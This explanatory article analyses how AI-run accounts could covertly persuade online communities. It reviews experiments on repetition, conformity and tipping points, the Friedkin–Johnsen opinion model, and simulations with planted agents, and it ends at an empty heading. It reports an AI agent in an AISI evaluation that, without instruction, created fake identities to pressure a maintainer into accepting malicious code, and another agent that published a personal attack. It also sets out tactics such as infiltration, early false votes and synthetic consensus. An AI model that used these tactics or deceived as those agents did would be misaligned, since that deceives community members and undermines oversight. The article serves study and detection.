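# Covert persuasion by AI systems in online communities: how it could work and how it would be detected

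## What counts as covert persuasion in an online community

Covert persuasion is an attempt to change what people believe or do while hiding something important about its source. In an online community (a forum, a comment section, a group chat), it normally comes from an account. The persuasion is covert if the account hides any of four things: that an AI is speaking, who the speaker really is, who directs it, or that several accounts act as one. People ran such accounts by hand for years. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the posts, answer the replies and keep an invented life story consistent, so an account can pass as an ordinary member without a person supervising it.

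Persuasion can be covert whether or not the message is true. Organised campaigns of this sort are known as influence operations, which *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) defines as covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience, whether the content is true or false and whoever spreads it. In a statement on networks of fake accounts, quoted in *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), Facebook similarly objected to actors who conceal the organisation behind a campaign or make it look more popular than it is. A moderator who looks only for falsehoods will therefore miss a planted account (one run for an operator but presented as an independent member) if all its posts are accurate.

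### The four hidden elements

In a hypothetical town forum, members are arguing over whether the council should sell the public swimming pool. Marta, a real resident, posts her own opinion under her own name but hides that a language model writes every reply. Another account claims to be a retired lifeguard who worked at the pool for twenty years, but this is a persona, an invented identity and history. A third account is clearly labelled as a bot and answers questions about running costs, but nobody on the forum knows that its operator, the body that directs it, is the developer who wants the land. Finally, eight residents post in favour of the sale under their own names and admit to help from a chatbot, but none mentions that they are coordinating their posts from a single brief.

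Real cases usually combine more than one form of concealment. University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a debate forum, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that people objected to both the automation and the fabricated identities. A persona also needs more than fluent prose. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which focuses on the risk in Africa, lists names, profile pictures, accents, regional references, religious symbols and political memories as cues an operator could combine to signal group membership. It predicts that campaigns mixing people and AI are more likely than fully autonomous ones, because effective operations still depend on networks with local roots.

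Coordination is the hardest of the four to judge because honest people coordinate all the time. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties. Activists can act together without misrepresenting who they are, and a person with one fake account is inauthentic even if they act alone. Researchers worry that AI could combine these properties at scale. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memory, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to replies in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could produce synthetic consensus, the appearance that many independent people agree when one operator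 controls all the accounts.

Some scholars use "covert" differently. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. This definition concerns the method of persuasion, while the four elements above concern its source. Persuasion can be covert in one sense but not the other. For example, a reader may know that the pool bot belongs to the developer and still not notice that it always mentions the repair bill first.

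### A true argument from a false persona

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation influences people without offering such reasons. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" for both and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception, which means planting false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

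Suppose the invented lifeguard posts the council's accounts, which correctly show that the pool loses £200,000 a year. Anyone can check that figure. But the post also contains a second, unstated argument, that someone who loved the pool and gave it twenty years now thinks it should close. That argument is false, and readers can't check it. A survey would record the same opinion from readers convinced by the accounts, who have a reason for it, and readers convinced by the lifeguard's change of heart, who have been deceived.

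Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and the lifeguard case shows why this matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most theories into three groups.

- On one view, manipulation bypasses reason, typically because the influence or the intention behind it stays hidden. The lifeguard qualifies. The difficulty for this view is that nagging and guilt trips are perfectly visible and still seem manipulative.
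- On the trickery view, the manipulator induces a faulty belief, emotion or reason. The lifeguard qualifies again, though peer pressure need not involve any trick.
- On the pressure view, the manipulator makes refusal costly without going as far as coercion. One friendly lifeguard exerts no pressure. Twenty personas who mock anybody defending the pool certainly do. This view has trouble with pure misdirection, which puts no pressure on anyone.

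The post therefore combines rational persuasion, through its argument, with manipulation, through its persona. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames the client's body. A fair test for the forum is whether readers would keep their new opinion after learning who wrote the post. This test does not catch selective omission, because an operator who uses only true facts still chooses which ones to leave out.

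### Operators, agents and ordinary chatbots

In the swimming-pool examples, a person chose to hide something, but an AI agent can also deceive people without being asked to. An agent is a language model connected to software so that it can carry out tasks with little human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such deception in July 2026 while evaluating how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Although nobody had instructed it to deceive, the agent created fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer into approving the code, which the maintainer refused to do.

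That was one sustained line of activity in an evaluation of 122 runs, 10 of which involved unsanctioned actions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and it cannot yet say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The incident shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs when agents are in ordinary use.

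Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether an agent acted on its own initiative or on an operator's orders. In *Malicious AI*, Schneier (2026) relays a software maintainer's account of rejecting an agent's code and then finding that the agent had published a personal attack. The agent was openly an AI, but its owner was unknown. The maintainer called the agent's action autonomous, but a commenter on the post objected that nobody can know this without seeing the prompt.

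Ordinary chatbots also influence opinion, even with no campaign behind them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average, and that sycophantic chatbots endorse a user's beliefs almost 50% more often than other people do when judging the same situation. It calls the result manipulation, but a stricter definition would not. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) asks whether a system has an incentive to influence people, acts with intent, and exerts its influence covertly. It counts intent as present when the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. AISI's agent plausibly meets that test, whereas a chatbot that flatters everyone because its training rewarded flattery does not. A model's slant can still become part of covert persuasion if someone like Marta lets the model argue for her,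 because her neighbours then get its leanings under her name.

### How a community ranks and moderates

A forum is organized into threads, each made up of a post and the replies beneath it. Many people read threads without ever writing in them, so a persona that argues with one stubborn member may be trying to persuade everyone else reading. On many sites, members vote posts up or down. The votes show readers what others think, and they also help determine which posts the site's ranking algorithm places near the top. If a site scores posts by the base-10 logarithm of their votes, with a deduction for age, going from one vote to ten lifts a post as much as going from ten to a hundred. Under a rule like that, a handful of planted accounts voting early can raise a post more than a crowd that votes later.

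Fake conversation can serve the same purpose as fake votes. In Salon, Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University, described a network of more than a thousand AI-driven accounts on Twitter, now X, that promoted cryptocurrency scams. The accounts replied to and reposted one another and human users, which led the recommendation algorithm to show their posts to more people. Menczer connects such tactics with social proof, the tendency to take what others appear to think or do as evidence of what is right.

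Reputation builds up more slowly. It may be a visible score, a badge, the age of an account or just that regulars recognise the name. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) notes that people come to Reddit-like communities for information, emotional support and practical help. A persona can earn goodwill by offering any of these before it argues for anything. *The Information in Emotion Communication* observes that many coordinated campaigns post innocuous material for months before turning to their real purpose.

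Moderators, often volunteers, write a community's rules, remove posts and ban accounts. They rely mainly on what members can see and report. The company that owns the platform may also have login records and device data, and it usually controls how posts are ranked. A group chat generally has an administrator and a list of members but no votes or ranking, so apparent agreement there depends on who speaks and how often.

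### What language models made cheaper

Before language models, people had to write the posts for fake accounts. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to pose as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and misused idioms or repeated grammatical errors often gave such accounts away. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses press reports on Russian operations to estimate what this writing cost. Writers earned roughly $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an expected cost of $0.44 a post, compared with about $0.01 for a post from a 2023 model working alone. Musser thought it more likely that people would review a model's drafts, and calculated that this would save money even if only about a quarter of the drafts were usable, and up to 70% with a highly reliable model. Models also make it easier to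 sound local and to word the same message differently for every account, which removes the copied text that exposed many earlier campaigns. But Musser's figures cover only writing. Operators must also obtain accounts, keep them running and find an audience, which for some operations costs more than the writing.

### How researchers measure a change of opinion

People change their minds for many reasons, including simply having talked something over. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, as did 31% of those who talked to a balanced one. The disagreement therefore accounts for a difference of at most 28 percentage points, and that figure is rough because the study had only 83 participants across three groups.

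The balanced group is the comparison, or control, group. In a randomized experiment, chance decides who meets the persuader and who goes into the control group, so on average the groups differ only in the treatment. The meaning of the result depends on what the control group did. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave their control group static cards that also favoured one side. Their results for 10,101 participants therefore show the effect of talking with a model compared with reading one-sided cards, which is a harder comparison than giving the control group no material.

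The effect size is the difference between the groups, and it can be measured in several units. If 40% of the control group support the sale and 44% of the treated group do, the effect is 4 percentage points. In many studies, participants instead rate their support from 0 to 100, and researchers compare the groups' averages. Simon cites a British experiment in which conversations with AI moved attitudes by about 10 points on such a scale. This doesn't mean that 10% of people switched sides, since everyone may have shifted a little without anyone crossing the midpoint.

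To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a 10-point shift is 0.4 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that shift moves a person from the middle of the control group to above about 66% of it. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If 20% of one group and 33% of another sign a petition, the odds of signing are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 2. The odds ratio is therefore about 2, although the share who signed is only 1.65 times as large in the second group.

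Researchers need to measure four outcomes separately: exposure (the post reached someone's screen), engagement (the person clicked, voted, replied or shared), belief and behaviour. Laboratory studies secure exposure by paying participants, but a forum post has to attract its own readers, and Simon considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them once they listen. If 200 people on a forum of 10,000 members read a post and it changes the minds of 4% of them, it has persuaded eight people. Exposure can also be very uneven. Schroeder and colleagues recount that during the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

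Engagement is a poor measure of belief. It includes angry replies and likes from other planted accounts, but not readers who are persuaded without responding. An operation can also influence what people do without any measured change in what they believe. For example, the same Russian agency organised rival protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston that would not otherwise have taken place.

Akbulut and colleagues measured both belief and behaviour, and found different effects on the two. On questions of public policy, participants who had talked to the model were more willing to sign a petition than those who had read the cards, but the groups did not differ significantly in whether they donated part of their bonus. In the finance task, participants who had talked to the model were more willing to stake bonus money on their chosen investment. In the health task, both measures of belief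 differed significantly between the groups, one of them partly because a version of the model strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. But the groups did not differ significantly in whether people would consult a health adviser or pay for a trial of the supplement they had chosen.

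## Experiments on how repetition and apparent majorities move people

An operator with many planted accounts can repeat a claim under different names and make an opinion look more common than it is. Psychologists studied both tactics long before language models existed, and the fear of covert persuasion in communities rests largely on their experiments. Some of these experiments measured only compliance, which is going along with a group in public, and people who comply may not believe the group in private. Few of the experiments asked about anything like a political or moral opinion.

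### Repeated statements seem truer

In a typical experiment on repetition, people read a set of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate how true those statements are, along with some new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The leading explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

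*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the estimated effect was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

Results varied widely between studies around this average. For news headlines the effect was only 0.17, and for tests more than a week after the first reading it was 0.25. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately and after a day, a week and a month, and found the effect at every interval. Across all four, repeated statements scored an average of 4.52 for truth and new ones 4.14. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27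 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions, though not necessarily by the same amount each time.

Operators who use language models can give each account its own wording, and the evidence suggests that this does not weaken the effect of repetition. Studies that repeated only the gist of a statement found an effect at least as large as studies that repeated it word for word, although Ye and colleagues had only 16 results of that kind. How people first read a statement matters much more than whether its wording stays the same. When participants had to judge its truth at first sight, the later effect was 0.10, compared with 0.47 when they simply read it. Clear signs that a statement was false, such as corrections or an unreliable source, reversed the effect. Simple "false" or "disputed" labels had no reliable effect, nor did general warnings that some statements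 might be untrue.

Participants rate the statements alone, with no group to please, so these experiments measure private belief. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes that most of them use trivia, but the effect extends to contested subjects. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports it among people who accept the science. Those participants were still judging a claim of fact. Repetition might convince members of the town forum that the swimming pool loses £200,000 a year without changing their view of whether the town should pay for it.

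### Trust in a familiar member

Repeated contact could also work through trust, if members give more weight to a name they have known for months. There is much less evidence for this. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested the effect of a very short acquaintance. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site for a text chat in which an AI agent argued for healthier eating. For some participants, a second agent called Yuu joined as a fellow listener who was sceptical at first and then persuaded. On a five-point scale, people who had chatted with Yuu for five turns beforehand changed their attitude by 0.425 points more than people who had not.

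Participants reported their attitudes in a questionnaire after the chat, so the study measured something closer to private belief than to compliance. Most people already want to eat well, which makes it easier to persuade them on this topic. The preliminary chat was about the participant's own shortcomings in exercise, sleep or cleaning, so it may have made people more interested in self-improvement as well as more familiar with Yuu. Five turns of small talk are also a poor approximation of the months of helpful posts that could earn a planted account its reputation.

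### Going along with a majority

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of a line after hearing other members of their group answer aloud. *The power of social influence* recounts that six of the other members were working for Asch and gave obviously wrong answers. On average, 35% of the real participants followed them. Because participants also answered in front of the group, this figure measures public compliance, and someone could give the wrong answer while still seeing which line was right.

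Later researchers have repeated the experiment in many countries. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a Bosnian replication with 76 political science students, in which 59% conformed at least once, a looser measure than Asch's average. The students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group, which suggests why an operator would give a persona the local references and loyalties of the community it enters.

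Judging lines is very different from arguing about politics, but a few researchers have used similar methods to study social and political opinions. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* describes an early study by Kenneth Hardy, who placed one man among six confederates to discuss divorce. The confederates gave reasons as well as opinions, as planted accounts would. This made the study more realistic, but a participant who changed his mind may have responded to the arguments rather than to the number of people making them. The same article cites work by Levitan and Verhulst, who found that people's political attitudes changed after they met a unanimously opposed group, even without any discussion, and that the change lasted, which is hard to explain as politeness.

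Most forum readers are also under less pressure than Asch's participants, who had to answer in turn with everyone listening. Someone reading a thread about the pool can disagree with every comment without having to say so.

### A false first vote on a real site

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested whether one false vote on a comment could change how later readers rated it. They gave randomly chosen comments an initial vote up or down and compared their later ratings with those of untouched comments. According to MIT News, the experiment ran for five months on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit and covered 101,281 comments.

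A false up-vote made a positive rating 32% more likely and raised the comment's final rating by 25%. These are relative figures, so if 5 readers in 100 would normally have voted for a comment, between 6 and 7 would do so after the false vote. The size of the up-vote effect varied by topic, and it arose partly because more people voted and partly because they voted differently. Readers tended to correct false down-votes, so an operator could expect more from promoting friendly comments than from burying hostile ones, at least on a site like this.

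The setting is closer to the conditions a planted account works in than any laboratory is, since the readers were using their own site and did not know about the false votes. But votes measure engagement rather than belief, and members of the pool forum might vote for a post just because it is funny.

### Minorities that overturn a convention

An operator may not need the appearance of a majority. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied how large a committed minority must be to change an established practice. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes 10 groups of 20 people who earned money by agreeing on a linguistic norm, in this case a name. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates joined and consistently used a different one.

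*The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, a first-person account of the research in Atlas of Science, reports that minorities of 17%, 19% and 21% failed to get their groups to adopt a new name, but that at 25% the group changed quickly. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports that use of the new name reached 72% in groups where the minority was at least 25%.

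This experiment is better evidence about a forum's conventions, such as which terms members use or what they treat as normal to say, than about members' moral or political views. The players had no private belief to give up, since neither name was more correct than the other, and the researchers paid them to match their partners. Someone who wants to keep the pool earns nothing by agreeing with the accounts that want to sell it. People often overlook these differences and cite the result as if a quarter of any community could change that community's opinions.

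The threshold also varies. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) used a mathematical model in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* to show that it depends on group size and on how readily people change their views, and that it can be very small. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that when language models played a similar game among themselves, the committed share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model.

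Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and AI agents in the same game. Groups of 24 spent 40 rounds describing one abstract shape to randomly assigned, anonymous partners, and tried to make their descriptions match. Agents made up from 0% to 75% of each group. In the main experiment, the agents had no instructions to push a particular description.

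When agents made up an eighth of the group, the members ended up agreeing more closely than an all-human group did. When agents made up a third or half, the members agreed less closely than an all-human group. Agreement recovered when agents made up three quarters, but the group settled on descriptions typical of the agents. From a third upward, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. An operator whose agents make up a third of a discussion might therefore disrupt the members' agreement without getting them to agree on something else.

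Chen and colleagues also asked people whether they agreed with the final description. Agreement was lower in the 75% group than in the group with few agents, even though both had converged on a shared wording, so people had complied without being convinced. The evidence is weak because each proportion of agents appears to have been tested in only one group, and the 75% group had only six people. The task was also to describe a shape, so participants had no principle to defend.

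### Several AI agents compared with one

To test whether having more speakers is more persuasive, researchers must keep the arguments the same while changing how many speakers deliver them. Song, Tan and colleagues did this in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), in which 93 participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The single agent presented every argument, while the larger groups divided the same arguments among their members.

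People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, but each group had only about thirty people, so the true effect could be a third of that. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. The researchers suspect that unanimous opposition from five agents felt like coercion and made some people resist. When the agents agreed with participants, people who talked to five became more extreme than those who talked to three, but neither group differed significantly from people who talked to one.

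The topics were matters of public debate, and participants gave their final opinions in a survey, away from the agents, so the experiment is closer to a community's real disagreements than experiments with lines or names are. One participant compared the agents to "a high school clique". However, the effect appeared on only one of the two topics. A host also told participants when the agents agreed with one another, which probably made the majority harder to ignore.

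Sasaki and Inaba found that adding a second agent, Yuu, helped persuasion less than the title of their paper suggests. When Yuu gave in, people became more accepting at that moment in the conversation, but by the end their attitudes had not changed significantly more than those of people who had talked to the persuader alone. When Yuu never gave in, attitudes moved clearly less than with the lone persuader, by 0.358 points. A single visible holdout therefore weakened the persuasion more than a convert strengthened it, which is encouraging for communities where real members still feel able to object.

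Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, varied how agreement developed over time. They put 127 people from Britain and the United States in group chats with three agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed the participant and two supported them. In the third, the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

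On factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all the agents opposed them. On questions of value, they moved about 7 points less on a 100-point scale, and the differences between conditions were smaller and less consistent. Participants ended up more confident when the agents gradually switched sides than when the agents stayed divided, although some grew suspicious when an agent switched without explanation. Participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted often hardened their original position. Lee and Lee did not test a single agent on its own for comparison, and three opponents may have supplied more opposing arguments than one would. Their results therefore show how patterns of agreement affected participants, but not what the extra agents contributed.

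Covert accounts might have more influence than these openly artificial groups. Participants in Song and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to AI. They felt more pressure from several agents than from one, but did not report being more influenced by the agents as a source of information. The researchers suggest that people see AI agents as drawing on the same underlying system, so they treat agreement among five agents as repetition. Residents who mistook five personas for five neighbours would not have that reason to discount them. Chen and colleagues found that people were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI, except in the group where agents were the large majority. But none of the experiments on opinions compared disclosed agents with hidden ones, so they don't show how much, if at all, disguise increases influence.

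### What would have to hold over weeks

Most of the experiments on opinions took less than an hour, but a planted account can stay in a forum for months. Whether small effects add up depends first on how quickly they fade. Suppose one week's posts move a reader 2 points on a 100-point scale. If nothing fades, ten weeks of posts move the reader 20 points. If half of the accumulated shift fades before each new week, the total never passes 4 points. Repetition still affects ratings of trivia after a month, and Levitan and Verhulst saw political attitudes persist. But no experiment described here measured how quickly the effect of repeated posts on a moral or political view fades.

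The same people must also keep reading, and later posts must work about as well as earlier ones. The results with five agents and with scripted-sounding ones give reason to doubt that later posts would, because pressure that members notice can move them in the opposite direction. An operator could tailor its messages to individual readers, which the classic experiments on repetition and majorities did not test. Genuine members would also post corrections and objections, which can undo part of the effect.

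Whether people privately believe what they post may matter less for the community than for any one member. If a resident posts in favour of selling the pool just to avoid an argument, other readers see a real neighbour who agrees, and may give that more weight than anything a persona wrote. The influence could then spread through people who were never persuaded themselves. Muchnik and colleagues observed a similar effect with votes, where one false up-vote attracted genuine ones and the effect accumulated. None of these experiments tracked this process in a community's opinions.

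## Mathematical models and simulations of communities with planted accounts

The experiments on repetition and majorities mostly measured what happened to one person in one sitting. A model can simulate a whole community over many rounds, including how members whose opinions have shifted go on to influence others, which those experiments could not track. But modellers have to assume in advance how people respond to one another, and their results can be no more reliable than those assumptions.

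### An equation for a community's opinion

In the DeGroot model, one of the simplest models of opinion, people repeatedly replace their own view with a weighted average of the views around them. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) explains that Friedkin and Johnsen extended this idea in 1990 to include people's existing beliefs and prejudices. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, other people can change members' views, but members' starting views continue to influence them.

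Let an opinion be a number from 0 to 1. On the town forum, 0 means firmly against selling the swimming pool and 1 means firmly in favour. In each round, every member forms a new opinion by the following rule, which *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) gives in a more general form:

new opinion = (1 − λ) × starting view + λ × average view the member sees

λ (lambda) stands for susceptibility. A member with λ = 0 never changes opinion, and a member with λ = 1 adopts the average opinion. A planted account acts like a member with λ = 0 and an opinion of 1. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) treats stubborn participants this way, holding their opinions fixed and calculating how those opinions spread to everyone else.

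The full model allows every member a different λ and a different set of contacts. In a simpler version, all real members start from the same view s, have the same λ and see the same mixture of voices, of which a share p is planted. If real members currently hold opinion x, the average view on display is p × 1 + (1 − p) × x. Opinion comes to rest when another round no longer changes it:

x = (1 − λ)s + λ[p + (1 − p)x]

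Collecting the terms in x on the left gives x[1 − λ(1 − p)] = (1 − λ)s + λp, and therefore:

x = [(1 − λ)s + λp] / [1 − λ(1 − p)]

*Opinion Dynamics Incorporating Higher-Order Interactions* (2021) cites a proof that opinions in the full model settle at an equilibrium, provided every member keeps some attachment to their starting view.

Suppose members begin at s = 0.4, leaning slightly against the sale. With λ = 0.5 and 5% of voices planted, the formula gives 0.225 / 0.525, or about 0.43. The table shows how the result changes with other values.

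| Susceptibility | 5% of voices planted | 20% of voices planted |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

At λ = 0.5, an operator who quadruples the planted share brings the average member only to the midpoint, whereas at λ = 0.9 the original 5% is enough to push the average past it. The resting opinion is a weighted average of the members' starting view and the planted one. With a 5% planted share, the planted view has a weight of about 5% at λ = 0.5 and 31% at λ = 0.9. The weight is higher at λ = 0.9 because members who shift pull more strongly on the others. If λ were exactly 1, any planted share, however small, would eventually bring everyone to full support for the sale.

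The shift also takes longer in a more susceptible community. With 5% of voices planted, 90% of the shift takes about 3 rounds at λ = 0.5 and about 15 rounds at λ = 0.9. A round has no fixed length, so a moderator cannot use the model to tell whether the shift would take days or months.

Stubborn residents reduce the operator's influence. When λ is 0.9, the other members settle at 0.45 instead of 0.59 if a further 5% of voices belong to people who will never accept the sale. This result is consistent with the experiment in which one visible holdout weakened an AI persuader.

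### Applying the model to a real forum

*Countering Election Sway* reports Friedkin and Bullo's claim that this is the only opinion model tested in a consistent series of experiments on human subjects. That is a reason to take its general form seriously, but it does not give a moderator the value of λ for a particular forum. Researchers often just choose a value. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), for example, draws each member's susceptibility at random to illustrate the model. Susceptibility probably also varies by topic, since participants in the group-chat experiments moved less on questions of value than on questions of fact. With 5% of voices planted, the operator has little effect on the average member if λ = 0.2 but wins that member over if λ = 0.9.

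The planted share p is easier to estimate, but it is a share of the voices that members see, which can be very different from the share of accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) describes an extreme case on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where four accounts, 0.02% of the total, posted 131,399 comments and produced 32.4% of all activity. The paper concludes that one person ran all four. If comments on the pool forum had the same imbalance and readers saw them all equally, the members in the example would settle at 0.55 with λ = 0.5, but someone counting suspicious accounts would see almost no problem.

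It is also unclear whether x measures what people believe. *Opinion Dynamics* describes a version in which each member has a private opinion that never changes and an expressed opinion that responds to others. On this reading, the formula describes public compliance, and a forum could appear to favour the sale while every resident still privately opposes it.

If the operator leaves and p falls to zero, the formula gives x = s for any λ below 1, so the community drifts all the way back to its starting view. But *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that the anchor may come from the media or other sources instead of a person's first opinion. If the planted posts change the anchor, their effect continues after the accounts are gone.

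### Planted accounts in a simulated news feed

The equation gives every visible voice the same weight, but posts on a real platform compete for limited attention. A group at Indiana University has simulated that competition. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) describes an early version. A later version, in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024), is based on the follower network of 10,006 real Twitter accounts and adds planted accounts equal to 5% of that number, or about 500.

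At each step, a simulated account either posts a new message or reshares one of the 15 most recent messages in its feed. It is more likely to reshare a message that is appealing, recent and already popular with the accounts it follows. Every message also has a quality score, representing properties such as accuracy, and the planted accounts post only messages of zero quality. The researchers measured the average quality of messages in the feeds of the other accounts, which represent real users. The simulation does not model opinions or persuasion.

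Truong and colleagues compared several tactics. Infiltration, in which the operator gets members to follow the planted accounts, had the largest effect. When each member had a 10% chance of following each planted account, average quality fell to less than half of its normal level. Giving planted messages 64 times the exposure of genuine ones reduced quality to less than 70% of normal, and making every planted message irresistibly appealing reduced it to about 70%. All three tactics together reduced it to 30%.

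With 500 planted accounts, a 10% chance of following each one means that the average member follows 50 of them. Members follow about 180 genuine accounts on average, so more than a fifth of the accounts in a typical feed are planted. If every account were equally active and nobody reshared planted messages, quality would fall by roughly a fifth. Most of the additional loss must come from members resharing the messages. The researchers tested the other two tactics with infiltration held at 1%. Infiltration did the most harm over the ranges they chose, but this does not establish that gaining followers is always more effective than posting more often.

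Operators did less damage to the network as a whole when they concentrated on influential users, because the messages piled up in a few feeds, competed with one another and did not reach most other members. Targeting one political side had a similar result. The targeted members themselves were worse off, however, so a small community could still suffer more harm if it were the target.

The earlier simulation by Lou and colleagues showed an abrupt drop in quality once people followed about 1% of the planted accounts. It could also reproduce a pattern in real data, in which true and false stories reached equally large audiences. The group had previously published an explanation of that pattern that didn't involve planted accounts, but retracted it after finding an error. The simulation shows that planted accounts could produce the pattern, but something else may have produced it on Facebook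 and Twitter.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated members all behave alike, and that a member is as likely to reshare a message after the first exposure as after the fifth. Members also never unfollow or block anyone. Writing in Salon, Menczer describes infiltration as by far the most effective tactic in what appears to be this study, and adds that AI accounts inside a group can create an illusion of broad agreement. The simulation supports only the first claim. Truong and colleagues write that they examined how planted accounts suppress good information, not whether those accounts can persuade a community of a particular opinion.

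### Eighty agents against two hundred simulated members

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated changes of opinion by using language models to play 200 members of a discussion, each based on the recorded history of a Reddit user. The instructions for each member included a starting stance and a measure of how much that user's stance had varied in the past. The researchers then added 80 AI agents that always argued against the initial majority, ran the discussion for 50 rounds and had a language model classify the stance of every post.

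| Topic and side taken by the 80 agents | Share on that side without the agents | Share with the agents | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, against | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Capitalism, against | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 |
| Feminism, against | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |
| Brexit, in favour | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 |

The agents made up 29% of all participants, yet the side they supported remained a minority on all four topics. The results varied too much for an average to mean much. He and colleagues attribute this variation to the strength of the existing consensus, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. Their own figures fit that explanation poorly. Without the agents, 89.4% of simulated members ended up in favour of capitalism and 79.5% in favour of feminism, so the larger majority was the one that shrank.

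For the topic of abortion, the researchers also varied the number of agents. Five or 20 agents had no detectable effect, 40 had some effect, and 80 and 160 had progressively larger effects. The Friedkin–Johnsen model has no such threshold. In the pool example with λ = 0.5, a planted share equal to 20 agents among 200 members would move opinion from 0.40 to 0.45.

In another of the paper's experiments, the number of accounts mattered less than how many people saw them. He and colleagues put a single agent among 50 simulated members and changed the proportion who saw its posts. The share against was 10.4% when nobody saw them, 23.4% when half the members did and 42.9% when everyone did. One agent that everyone could see shifted opinion more than 80 agents had on abortion in the larger group. On a real forum, this would mean that the ranking of posts matters at least as much as the number of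 planted accounts. The result may also mean that simulated members are persuaded too easily, since one persistent opponent rarely converts a third of a real forum.

He and colleagues removed the 80 agents partway through some runs on abortion to see whether the effect lasted. When the agents left after round 10, opinion returned almost to normal, with a final difference of 1 point. When they left after round 30, a difference of 5.5 points remained. The paper calls this result equivalent to leaving the agents in place, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.5 points it reports for agents that stayed throughout. Some effect still remained, though, whereas the simple equation predicts none. In the simulation, members who had changed sides kept posting, which kept the new view in circulation.

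### Agents that coordinate with little direction

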